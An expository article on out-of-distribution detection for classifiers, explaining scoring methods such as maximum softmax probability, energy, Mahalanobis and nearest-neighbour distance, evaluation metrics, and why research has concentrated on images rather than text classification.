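# Out-of-distribution detection: why research has concentrated on images and what text classification loses

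## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

A text classifier assigns each piece of text to one class from a fixed list. A bank's chat assistant, for example, might sort each customer message into one of a few dozen intents, such as checking a balance or making a transfer, and then act on the result. If a customer types "how are my sports teams doing", none of the intents fits, but the classifier still returns one, and the customer may get an account balance in reply. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs like this one, which differ from the classifier's training data, so that the system can abstain or ask a person.

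The sports question is one of 1,200 requests in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) that fit none of the dataset's 150 intents. The researchers set several classifiers to reject any request when their confidence fell below a cut-off. The most accurate one, built on the language model BERT, assigned 96% of the supported requests to the right intent but rejected only 52% of the unsupported ones. High accuracy on the listed classes is therefore a poor guide to how a system will handle messages outside them.

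Ordinary testing does not reveal this weakness, because developers mostly assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the closed-world assumption. A distribution is the whole pattern of inputs and labels, including how often customers ask about transfers and in what words. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other are OOD. If the assumption held in use, nobody would need a detector. But Larson and colleagues regard unsupported requests as inevitable, since most users do not know exactly what a system can do.

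A detector gives each input $x$ a single number, the OOD score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$
x \text{ counts as } \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}
$$

Nothing in this rule depends on the kind of input. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) applies it to images, and Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, apply it to text. Despite its name, the OOD score is high for ID-like inputs in both works and in all the formulas below. (Lang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which is worth checking before comparing formulas across papers.)

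Developers usually set the threshold so that a large share of ID data passes, typically 95%, as Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can list in advance everything a user might type. The best threshold depends on which errors do more harm. For a chat assistant, Larson and colleagues consider a missed OOD request worse than a false alarm, because the user gets a completely wrong answer instead of just being asked to try again. False alarms matter more in the document-processing system that Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) describe in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, because a person has to review every rejected document.

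### Which differences count

Almost any new text differs from the training data in some way, so "out-of-distribution" needs a narrower definition. Arora, Huang and He distinguish two kinds of change. Semantic shift is a change in the features that determine the label, and it typically involves unseen classes, as when a classifier trained on five news topics receives an article on a sixth. Background shift is a change in features unrelated to the label, such as domain, style or length. For example, a classifier trained to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews might receive book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but the words of praise are roughly the same and the two classes still apply. The two shifts often occur together, in which case Arora and colleagues classify the change by the more prominent one.

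Image researchers usually call the second kind "covariate shift". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in the inputs that doesn't change the relation between input and label, such as a different camera sensor. Lang and colleagues call it "non-semantic shift".

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag background shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most of the field looks only for semantic shift, because a good classifier ought to cope with a change of style. Some of Arora and colleagues' accuracy figures support that view. Their sentiment classifier, fine-tuned on short film-review extracts, was right 93.8% of the time on similar extracts, 92.0% on full-length film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. A detector that rejected all the business reviews would have discarded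 answers that were nearly all correct. But their classifier for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy when they moved it to a different dataset, and they class that change as mainly background shift too.

Yang and colleagues also define OOD inputs more loosely, as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition is probably more useful in practice because it shows that someone has to decide what the classifier is for. A hospital may want a model that rejects every scan from an unfamiliar machine, while a shop would not want its review classifier to reject every review of a new product.

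OOD inputs are also classed by how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble it, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For text, *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by domain. If the classifier handles requests for bank transfers, "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD, because it comes from the same domain but belongs to another class. If the classifier judges sentiment in film reviews, "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD. *Vision Also You Need* uses a dog and a wolf as its near-OOD pair.

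These labels are loosely defined. Baran and colleagues trained on news headlines and classed tweets on similar topics as near-OOD, although the sentences are built quite differently. The tweets fit neither label well under Liu and colleagues' rule, because they come from another source but cover much the same subjects. Baran and colleagues also add a third group, distinct-OOD, for texts in other languages. Anyone who claims that a method "solves far-OOD" therefore needs to name the datasets.

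### The same problem under other names

Several neighbouring fields work on nearly the same problem, and much text research appears under their names.

Anomaly detection separates normal inputs from abnormal ones without sorting the normal ones into classes. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label the known classes correctly and reject everything else. Yang and colleagues consider this the same problem as OOD detection for classification, except that open-set researchers usually test by holding out some classes of one dataset, while OOD researchers bring in other datasets. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead reserve the term open-set recognition for new classes within the same domain. Selective prediction lets a model abstain whenever its answer is too uncertain, including on difficult ID inputs. OOD generalisation has the reverse aim to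 detection, since the model should keep classifying correctly when the inputs change but the classes stay the same.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) found that these fields had developed independently and so had presented closely similar ideas as new. For example, training with outliers from another dataset is called "outlier exposure" in one line of work and "background modeling" in another.

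Researchers working on dialogue systems usually call the task "out-of-scope intent detection", where an out-of-scope intent is a request that fits none of the intents the system supports. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses the term, and tests its method on three sets of short requests and questions. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe their text classifiers as anomaly detectors when they use them to find OOD inputs. A search for "out-of-distribution" alone will therefore miss some of the work on text.

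### From words to class probabilities

The usual scores are all calculated from numbers that a classifier produces while choosing a label.

A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "positive" becomes "posi" and "tive". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the network adjusts these vectors using information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "transfer". One final vector represents the whole text. In models of the BERT family, it is usually the vector of a special marker token. For LLaMA, a family of larger models that predict text from left to right, Liu and colleagues use the vector of the last token.

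Training happens in two stages. During pretraining the model learns from a huge quantity of unlabelled text, by filling in hidden words (BERT) or by predicting the next token (LLaMA). Fine-tuning then continues the training on the labelled examples of one task. For a classifier, the developer normally adds a last layer that turns the text's embedding into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

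$$
p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}
$$

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Probabilities add up to 1 for every input, so none is left for "none of these". A classifier of banking intents therefore spreads the full 100% over those intents even when the message is about sports teams.

### Four basic scores

Post-hoc detectors, which developers can add to a trained classifier without retraining it, use the four scores below. The first two scores use the logits, and the last two use the embedding.

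**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the probability of the top class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) put forward in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

$$
S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \; p(y=k \mid x)
$$

It assumes that the classifier is less confident on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. The confidence values themselves need not be accurate.

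**The energy score** uses all the logits and skips the conversion into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input so that its negative, in the simplest case, is

$$
S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}
$$

The energy score relies on the logits being larger overall for inputs that resemble the training data. Suppose a two-class model gives one input logits of 8 and 3, and another input logits of 5 and 0. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 5 in both cases, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.993 for both inputs, but their energy scores are 8.007 and 5.007. The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, so the overall level of the logits cancels out.

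The same thing happens with real inputs. In the energy paper, an image classifier gave an ID picture an MSP of 1.0 and an OOD picture 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The overall level of the logits is still an imperfect signal, because some classes receive larger logits whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before applying the energy formula.

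Both scores need one logit per class, but a model that answers by generating text has no per-class logits. In the LLaMA experiments, Liu and colleagues instead used the model's output for the first token of each class name, and they renamed classes whose names began the same way ("position" became "location").

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the input's embedding, written $h(x)$, lies from the nearest class of training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, define the score as

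$$
S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)
$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far the training embeddings spread around their class averages in each direction. Its inverse gives distance more weight in directions where this spread is small. The score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on an image classifier's embeddings and found that the classes were not Gaussian. The score can still be useful when the assumption fails, but this isn't guaranteed.

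**K-nearest-neighbour distance** drops the assumption about shape. Sun and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, giving $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, store these vectors for the whole training set, and measure the distance from the new input to its $k$-th closest stored neighbour:

$$
S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert
$$

They used $k = 50$ for a dataset with ten classes and $k = 200$ for one with a hundred. The only assumption is that OOD inputs lie farther from the training embeddings than ID inputs do. Whether this holds depends as much on the model as on the data. If the network maps the sports question close to the balance enquiries, neither distance-based detector will catch it.

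### Measuring a detector

A detector's error rates depend on its threshold, so researchers want at least one measure that does not. They usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts, at every possible threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the area under it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

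If three ID messages score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD messages score 0.85 and 0.50, there are six pairs of one ID and one OOD message. The ID message scores higher in every pair except 0.60 against 0.85, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only three ID messages, the detector must accept all three to reach 95%, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.60. At 0.60, it accepts the OOD message that scored 0.85 and rejects the one that scored 0.50, which gives an FPR95 of 50%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still accept half the OOD messages at this threshold.

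Real results show the same gap. Liu and colleagues compared MSP with the energy score on an image classifier and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. With the energy score, AUROC was only one point higher (91.9% versus 90.9%), but FPR95 fell from 51% to 33%. The two scores look equivalent by AUROC alone, but the difference in FPR95 would matter to an engineer who had to run one of them.

Both measures also depend on the particular pair of datasets used. Sun and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten classes of everyday objects and animals, then tested Mahalanobis distance and k-nearest-neighbour distance on it. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 was 9% when the OOD images were photographs of house numbers and 84% when they were photographs of places. With k-nearest-neighbour distance, it was 28% and 48%, which is worse for house numbers but much better for places.

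Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 20 messages in 1,000 are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%, which would be a good result on many test sets. It catches 16 of the 20, but it also rejects 5% of the other 980 messages, which is 49. Only about a quarter of the messages that reach the human reviewer are OOD. Some papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does change with the proportion of OOD inputs, but that proportion is whatever the researchers happened to choose for their test.

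The last difficulty is specific to text papers, some of which reverse FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues report a "false alarm rate at 95% recall" (FAR95), which sets the threshold to detect 95% of the *OOD* inputs and measures the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. Arora and colleagues do the same. On the five messages above, catching both OOD messages requires a threshold just over 0.85, which also rejects the ID message at 0.60. That is one false alarm among three ID messages, or 33%, whereas FPR95 was 50% for the same detector and scores.

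The metric's name doesn't show which version a paper uses. Liu and colleagues also report "FAR@95" in their LLaMA study, but they treat OOD as the negative class, so their figure is an ordinary FPR95, measured at a fixed ID recall. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, so it is safer to compare across papers.

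## How far the research favours images, and why

Most research on OOD detection deals with images, as Lu and colleagues say in the August 2025 revision of their survey. Their table of common datasets lists 15 image datasets, 5 text datasets, 2 audio datasets and one entry for graph data (networks of linked items). It also includes a driving simulator, which has no fixed set of examples.

A list of datasets measures research effort only indirectly, because it depends on what the authors thought worth listing. Lu and colleagues mention other text datasets in their prose, such as 20 Newsgroups, but also other image datasets. Their table omits STAR and ROSTD, two dialogue datasets that Lang and colleagues describe. So three to one is a rough figure, and it counts datasets, not papers.

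In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 articles from 2015 to 2021 and recorded which data each one used. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small photographs in ten classes, appeared in 87% of them. CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) each appeared in 57%, and MNIST (handwritten digits) in 56%. The ten most popular sources all supplied image data, counting noise added to images.

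However, Recalcati and colleagues were building an image benchmark and refer readers elsewhere for other kinds of input, so they may well have left out text papers from the start. Their figures are better evidence of how few datasets image researchers shared than of how many people were working on text.

Counts of survey articles depend on who compiles them. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 earlier surveys by type of data. Eight cover only ordinary colour images, and none covers text. But the list omits Lang and colleagues' survey of text methods, which had come out two years before. Lu and colleagues describe two of the six earlier surveys they list as reviews of text methods. Li, Kang and colleagues work on three-dimensional data and presumably read mostly vision papers, so their list probably exaggerates the gap between images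 and text.

A newer group of papers uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sort 23 such methods from 22 papers, all for detecting OOD images. The number gives an idea of how active this line of work is, but not of the ratio of image to text research, because the survey covers only image methods. They call OOD detection "a major computer vision task", which is a fair description of their own field but leaves out text.

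### Text work under other names

Counts like these can miss text research that goes by other names, such as out-of-scope intent detection. This matters because Lang and colleagues name intent classification for dialogue systems as the most common application of OOD detection in text. For example, they review a method from a 2021 paper by Chen and Yu whose title uses the phrase "out-of-scope detection in dialogues" and doesn't mention OOD. Other relevant work is published under the name selective prediction, for tasks such as answering questions or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

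This affects some counts more than others. Three of the five text datasets in Lu and colleagues' table are for intent detection, so their count includes some of that work. A count of paper titles would miss much more of it.

Adding the neighbouring fields would not necessarily close the gap, because images dominate some of them too. Eight of the 12 surveys that Li, Kang and colleagues list are about anomaly detection, in areas such as factory inspection, driving and medicine, and their data are mostly images and 3D scans. Lang and colleagues report that detection without class labels, which they treat as classical anomaly detection, is rare in text research and more common in vision. Anyone who adds out-of-scope intents to the text count should therefore add anomaly detection to the image count. Images would very likely still lead, but the margin can't be calculated from these figures.

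### Images, text and speech in 2016

The field began with text and speech as well as images. Later surveys credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with introducing OOD detection under that name, and their 2016 paper tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on all three.

For sentiment, they trained a simple classifier on IMDB film reviews, then tested it on product reviews and short extracts from professional film critics. For topic classification, they left some subjects out of training and used those as the OOD data. They also tested part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, by training a tagger on *Wall Street Journal* articles and testing it on tweets and blog posts.

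| Kind of data | Training data (ID) | OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 95% |
| Images | CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes (SUN) | 91% |
| Images | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 85% |
| Text | IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| Text | IMDB film reviews | Extracts from professional film reviews | 94% |
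| Text | Reuters news, 40 subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95% |
| Text | Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2 other Reuters subjects | 92% |
| Text | 20 Newsgroups, 15 subjects | The 5 other subjects | 75% |
| Text, word by word | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Tweets | 80% |
| Text, word by word | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Blog posts | 61% |
| Speech | English recordings (TIMIT) | The same with street noise | 100% |
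| Speech | English recordings (TIMIT) | Chinese recordings | 85% |

Several of the text results are as good as the image results. The 75% for newsgroups is clearly lower than the 95% for CIFAR-10 against scenes, but the two experiments also differ in where the OOD examples came from. The newsgroup test used unseen classes from the same collection, which Hendrycks and Gimpel chose to test similar OOD examples, whereas the scene photographs came from a separate dataset. The Reuters tests also held out classes from one collection, but gave 92% and 95%.

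Going from film reviews to product reviews is a background shift, since both kinds are either favourable or unfavourable. The AUROC of 95% therefore shows that MSP detected the change of subject, which is different from detecting a class that the model has never seen. The blog posts were hard to detect because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, blogs are closer in style to newspaper articles than tweets are.

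These experiments gave researchers no good reason to abandon text. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that a basic test of any new method could include MNIST, CIFAR, IMDB and tweets, and they warned that demonstrations on vision alone might not carry over to other models and datasets.

However, their own paper already left text out of one set of experiments, without explaining why. In these, they tested a more elaborate detector, which adds a second network that reconstructs the input and a scorer that learns to tell clean training examples from distorted ones. They distorted speech by adding noise, and digits with blur, rotation or noise. Average AUROC rose from 80% to 97% on speech and from 93% to 100% on digits. A likely reason for omitting text is that slight noise leaves a recording or a picture recognisable, but there is no equally simple way to add slight noise to a sentence.

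### ODIN and the years that followed

The next influential method dropped text completely. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector called ODIN, which rescales the logits and makes a tiny change to each pixel before computing MSP. They defined the ID and OOD data as two distributions over the space of images. They also used only the image half of Hendrycks and Gimpel's test design, training networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and testing them on other photographs and on random noise.

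The improvement was large. FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped TinyImageNet pictures as OOD data, and from 83.3% to 44.0% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and shrunken photographs of scenes as OOD data. The second result left plenty of room for improvement. Researchers now had results to beat, all of them for images. In Recalcati and colleagues' sample, 55 of the 63 papers used CIFAR-10 as ID data.

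Text still appears in general papers on OOD detection, but often as an extra. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) covers several image datasets and adds one text dataset, 20 Newsgroups. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) includes a text experiment in an appendix to check the method in "non-image domains".

That appendix also shows a problem with treating text as an afterthought. Its experiment follows a text set-up from a 2018 paper on training with outliers, which makes comparison easy, but it uses a type of recurrent network that predates BERT. By 2024 most people building a text classifier would have started from a pretrained transformer such as BERT, and they could learn little from the result about how the method would work on one.

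Text researchers meanwhile published their own work, much of it on intent classification. Lang and colleagues note that some of their methods came from vision. Fewer methods seem to have passed from text to vision.

### Convenient datasets and shared code

According to Recalcati and colleagues, researchers tend to choose the same established datasets, such as CIFAR and MNIST, because they are easy to obtain and process, their small images allow quick experiments, and a new method can be compared with earlier ones. Image datasets are also easy to substitute for one another. Liang and colleagues cropped or shrank photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, after which any collection could serve as OOD data for a CIFAR classifier.

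This explains why image researchers all use the same images. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of text research, because text datasets can also be easy to obtain and interchangeable. Lang and colleagues point out that any text classification dataset can be used if some classes are held out, and that researchers can combine different collections of text to make new tests. Such tests may not measure the right thing, however. The text classifiers in the 2016 experiments were tiny by present standards. Hendrycks and Gimpel's sentiment model was a linear classifier on averaged word vectors, and they trained it for 15 passes over the data.

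The wish to compare results is a more convincing explanation. Someone with a new detector in 2018 had to show that it beat ODIN, and the published ODIN results were for CIFAR. The obvious choice was to repeat those experiments, since a text experiment would have meant producing all the competing results from scratch. This explanation for leaving out text is an inference, as Recalcati and colleagues do not discuss the reasons.

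Shared code probably strengthened the focus on images. *OpenOOD* (2022) brought 35 methods into one codebase, with OOD benchmarks built on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in their paper on version 1.5, introduce the task in terms of image classification and complain that inconsistent datasets and faulty evaluation had made progress hard to track across hundreds of papers. A common codebase is a sensible response, but it also makes image papers easier to write than text papers.

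OpenOOD was released in 2022, and the papers Recalcati and colleagues counted end in 2021, so it cannot have caused the concentration on images that already existed. In 2023, Lang and colleagues mentioned vision's comprehensive benchmarks when comparing the two fields, and left an experimental comparison of text methods to future work.

### Safety as a motive

Papers on OOD detection often open with examples from self-driving cars or medical scans. Lu and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that misjudges an unknown disease and a car that should hand control to a person in an unfamiliar situation. In their CLIP survey, Li and colleagues cite unidentified obstacles and lesions.

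Lu and colleagues cite real systems behind these examples. IDx-DR, an autonomous diagnostic system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, rejects poor or anomalous images and refers those cases to human experts. Tesla's "Shadow Mode" finds traffic situations where the software's predictions differ from what the human driver did. Five of the 24 entries in their table of applications involve text, and none of those five is in the industrial, healthcare or security groups.

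Judging by the experiments, the risk that mistakes with images can kill people doesn't explain very well why images received more attention. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of things like cats and lorries, and a researcher concerned mainly with road safety would be unlikely to choose it. Of the 15 image datasets in Lu and colleagues' table, three show road scenes and one contains medical images. Hendrycks and Gimpel began with a medical example, a diagnostic model that is confidently wrong, but they also ran tests on film reviews.

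Safety may still have made vision a more attractive field to work in or fund. The papers cited here use driving and medicine to explain why OOD detection matters, but none gives safety as a reason for leaving out text, so linking it to the imbalance is again an inference.

### Pixels and words

Another, more technical explanation is that text is discrete. A pixel can be made 1% brighter, but no token lies 1% of the way from "transfer" to "balance". ODIN depends on small, continuous changes to the input, so in its original form it cannot work on raw text. Lang and colleagues list discrete input among the reasons why text needs additional work on algorithms.

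This accounts for only some methods. The four basic scores use only logits or embeddings, which are continuous numbers in a text classifier too. Even a method that blends training examples can often blend their embeddings instead. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* does this in its text experiment.

Lang and colleagues also see an advantage in discrete input. Replacing phrases in training sentences and carefully filtering the results can produce good pseudo-OOD examples. Adding noise to pixels has been less successful for images. The difference between pixels and words therefore doesn't always favour images, so it can't fully explain why research has concentrated on them.

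Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, observe that many post-hoc detectors assume a classifier, whereas a language model usually generates text and has no fixed list of classes. Lang and colleagues make much the same point about translation and summarisation, where an early error can also spread through the rest of the output. This may well have discouraged researchers from transferring image methods to generative models, but it does not explain the neglect of text classifiers, which have class probabilities just as image classifiers do.

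These authors explain why text needs its own methods, but they don't give a history of the field. A difficult problem might just as easily have attracted researchers as deterred them.

### CLIP

CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into an embedding and another that does the same for text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". If $s_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between picture $x$ and the phrase for class $k$, a widely used OOD score called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) is

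$$
S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \; \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}
$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the score favours the best match. The method is MSP with similarities in place of logits. It is attractive because it needs no training images, only the names of the ID classes.

Results improved quickly. Lu and colleagues collect figures for CLIP-based methods with ImageNet as ID data and four other image datasets as OOD data. Average FPR95 fell from 43.9% with MCM to 25.4% with NegLabel, which adds many class names unlike the ID classes, and to 17.5% with the later CSP. Some of this progress may be less impressive than it looks because, as Li and colleagues warn in their survey, CLIP's pretraining data probably included many of the supposedly unknown categories. But researchers can test a new method on these datasets without training a network, and can see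 immediately how it ranks.

Although CLIP handles language, detection with CLIP is still image research, because the words describe the classes and the detector accepts or rejects pictures. This is also true of much of the work with large language models that Lu and colleagues review. Researchers use a language model to describe image classes or suggest names for unseen ones, then use its output to judge pictures. The LLaMA experiments by Liu, Zhan and colleagues are an exception, because their inputs were text.

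Li and colleagues describe a surge of research after CLIP. Miyai and colleagues, in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, see a significant shift in the field's definitions, settings and benchmarks. It is less clear that CLIP drew researchers away from text, since those who adopted it may already have been working on vision. CLIP was also released only in 2021, after CIFAR had dominated the image literature for years.

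None of these authors tested an explanation causally. That would require something like comparing publication rates before and after a good text benchmark appeared, or asking researchers how they chose their data. On timing alone, the need to compare with earlier results looks like the best explanation, since it applied from 2017 onwards. OpenOOD and CLIP came too late to start the trend, though both could have kept it going.

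### Signs of change in 2025 and 2026

Research on text is growing. *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) links the new interest in text to the rise of large language models and lists several recent benchmarks for text anomaly detection. Lu and colleagues also call OOD detection a crucial topic in language research and link its importance to the use of large language models in real applications.

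The work by Hofmann and colleagues is a good example of what this interest can produce. They started from a weakness in a common way of applying Mahalanobis distance to language models, which averages the embeddings of all the tokens first. If an ID text has two tokens with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and an OOD text has two with embeddings $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, both texts average to $(0,0)$ and the detector cannot distinguish them.

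One method learns which tokens to weight. In tests on a model that summarises BBC news articles, with texts from four other sources as OOD data, its average FPR95 was 4.7%, against 27.8% for the best competing method. The gain was much smaller on English-to-French translation, from 77.1% to 70.4%.

Text researchers are also getting better tools. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) presents an open-source library for building text classifiers, with OOD detection included. Its evaluation covers four degrees of difference from the training data:

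- unseen classes from the same broad category
- unseen classes from other categories in the same dataset
- texts from another dataset in a different domain
- artificial gibberish

The evaluation also includes AutoIntent, another text framework that supports OOD detection. These frameworks offer fewer methods than the 35 in OpenOOD, but they let a developer add a detector to a text classifier without writing one.

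Meanwhile, research on images has continued. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench*, a new benchmark for large vision-language models, which take images and text together, and again gave driving and medical assistance as reasons. *What Remains OOD?*, another benchmark for vision-language models, appeared in October 2026, and *Beyond Raw Similarity* introduced a new CLIP-based detector in November. The latter paper starts from the finding that a close match between a picture and a class name is enough for classification but not for reliable OOD detection, so image researchers still have work to do on CLIP.

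A handful of papers isn't enough to tell whether text's share of the research is growing. There is clearly more text work than there was, and the lack of ready-made tools is becoming less of an obstacle. But the gap in the number of papers has probably not narrowed much, and it may even have widened if vision-language work counts as image research. Yearly counts of papers by type of input would help to settle this, provided they include intent detection and selective prediction under text and define image research just as broadly.

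## How text inputs differ from images, and which methods fail to transfer

ODIN, the standard baseline for image detectors after 2017, is a good test of the claim that detection is harder on text because text is discrete. Its first step, temperature scaling, works on text unchanged. Its second step shifts the input slightly, which can't be done with discrete words.

### Temperature scaling

ODIN divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before it applies the softmax function:

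$$
S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}}
$$

The OOD score is the largest of these values, so $T=1$ gives ordinary maximum softmax probability (MSP). Liang and colleagues used temperatures as high as 1,000, which make all the class probabilities almost equal. This doesn't hurt detection, because a detector only needs to rank ID inputs above OOD inputs.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog logits of 8 for "dog", 7 for "cat" and 0 for "lorry", and gives an OOD picture logits of 5, 3 and 3. The dog picture should score higher, but at $T=1$ it scores 0.731 and the OOD picture scores 0.787, because the high "cat" logit lowers the dog picture's score. At $T=1000$ the order is correct, with scores of 0.33433 for the dog picture and 0.33378 for the OOD picture. At high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average of the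 others, which is 4.5 for the dog picture and 2 for the OOD picture. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a real picture of a dog with similar logits for "dog" and "cat".

Temperature scaling applies directly to a text classifier's logits, but it doesn't affect detection when there are only two classes. The top probability is then $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two logits. This probability rises with $d$ at every temperature $T$, so changing $T$ doesn't change the ranking of inputs, and AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Many text experiments use two-class sentiment classifiers, and for those any benefit from ODIN would have to come from its second step.

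### The step on the input

ODIN then changes the image slightly, in the direction that raises the score of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$
\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)
$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the rate at which the score changes as each colour value rises. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every colour value up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$ (0.0012 in the main example). The network then classifies the altered image, and the detector uses the new score.

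This raises the score of ID and OOD images alike, but not by the same amount. For a small $\varepsilon$,

$$
\log S_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) + \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) \rVert_1
$$

The last term adds up the sizes of the gradient over all the colour values in the image (3,072 for a 32-by-32 CIFAR image). Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for an ID image than for an OOD image with the same score, so the step moves the two scores apart. They took the idea from adversarial attacks, which use equally small changes to lower the score of the correct class.

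Together, the two steps cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in the result mentioned earlier, where the OOD images came from a separate dataset. When Liang and colleagues instead trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD images, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Out-of-scope intents are often more like those 20 classes than like a separate dataset, so text researchers may have lost less by not having ODIN than its best results suggest.

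### Why a word cannot move by 0.0012

Pixel values stored in an ordinary 8-bit image are discrete too. If they run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.0012 is less than a third of the gap between neighbouring levels, so saving the altered picture in that format would undo the change. But the levels have an order, and the network accepts any number between them.

Words have no numerical order, unlike pixel values. The simplest way to write a word as numbers is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. With a vocabulary of three words, "transfer" might be $(1,0,0)$, "balance" $(0,1,0)$ and "card" $(0,0,1)$. Every pair of words is $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so no word is closer than any other, and a small change to a word's vector produces a vector that doesn't represent any word. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*,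 gave this as their reason for not perturbing words directly.

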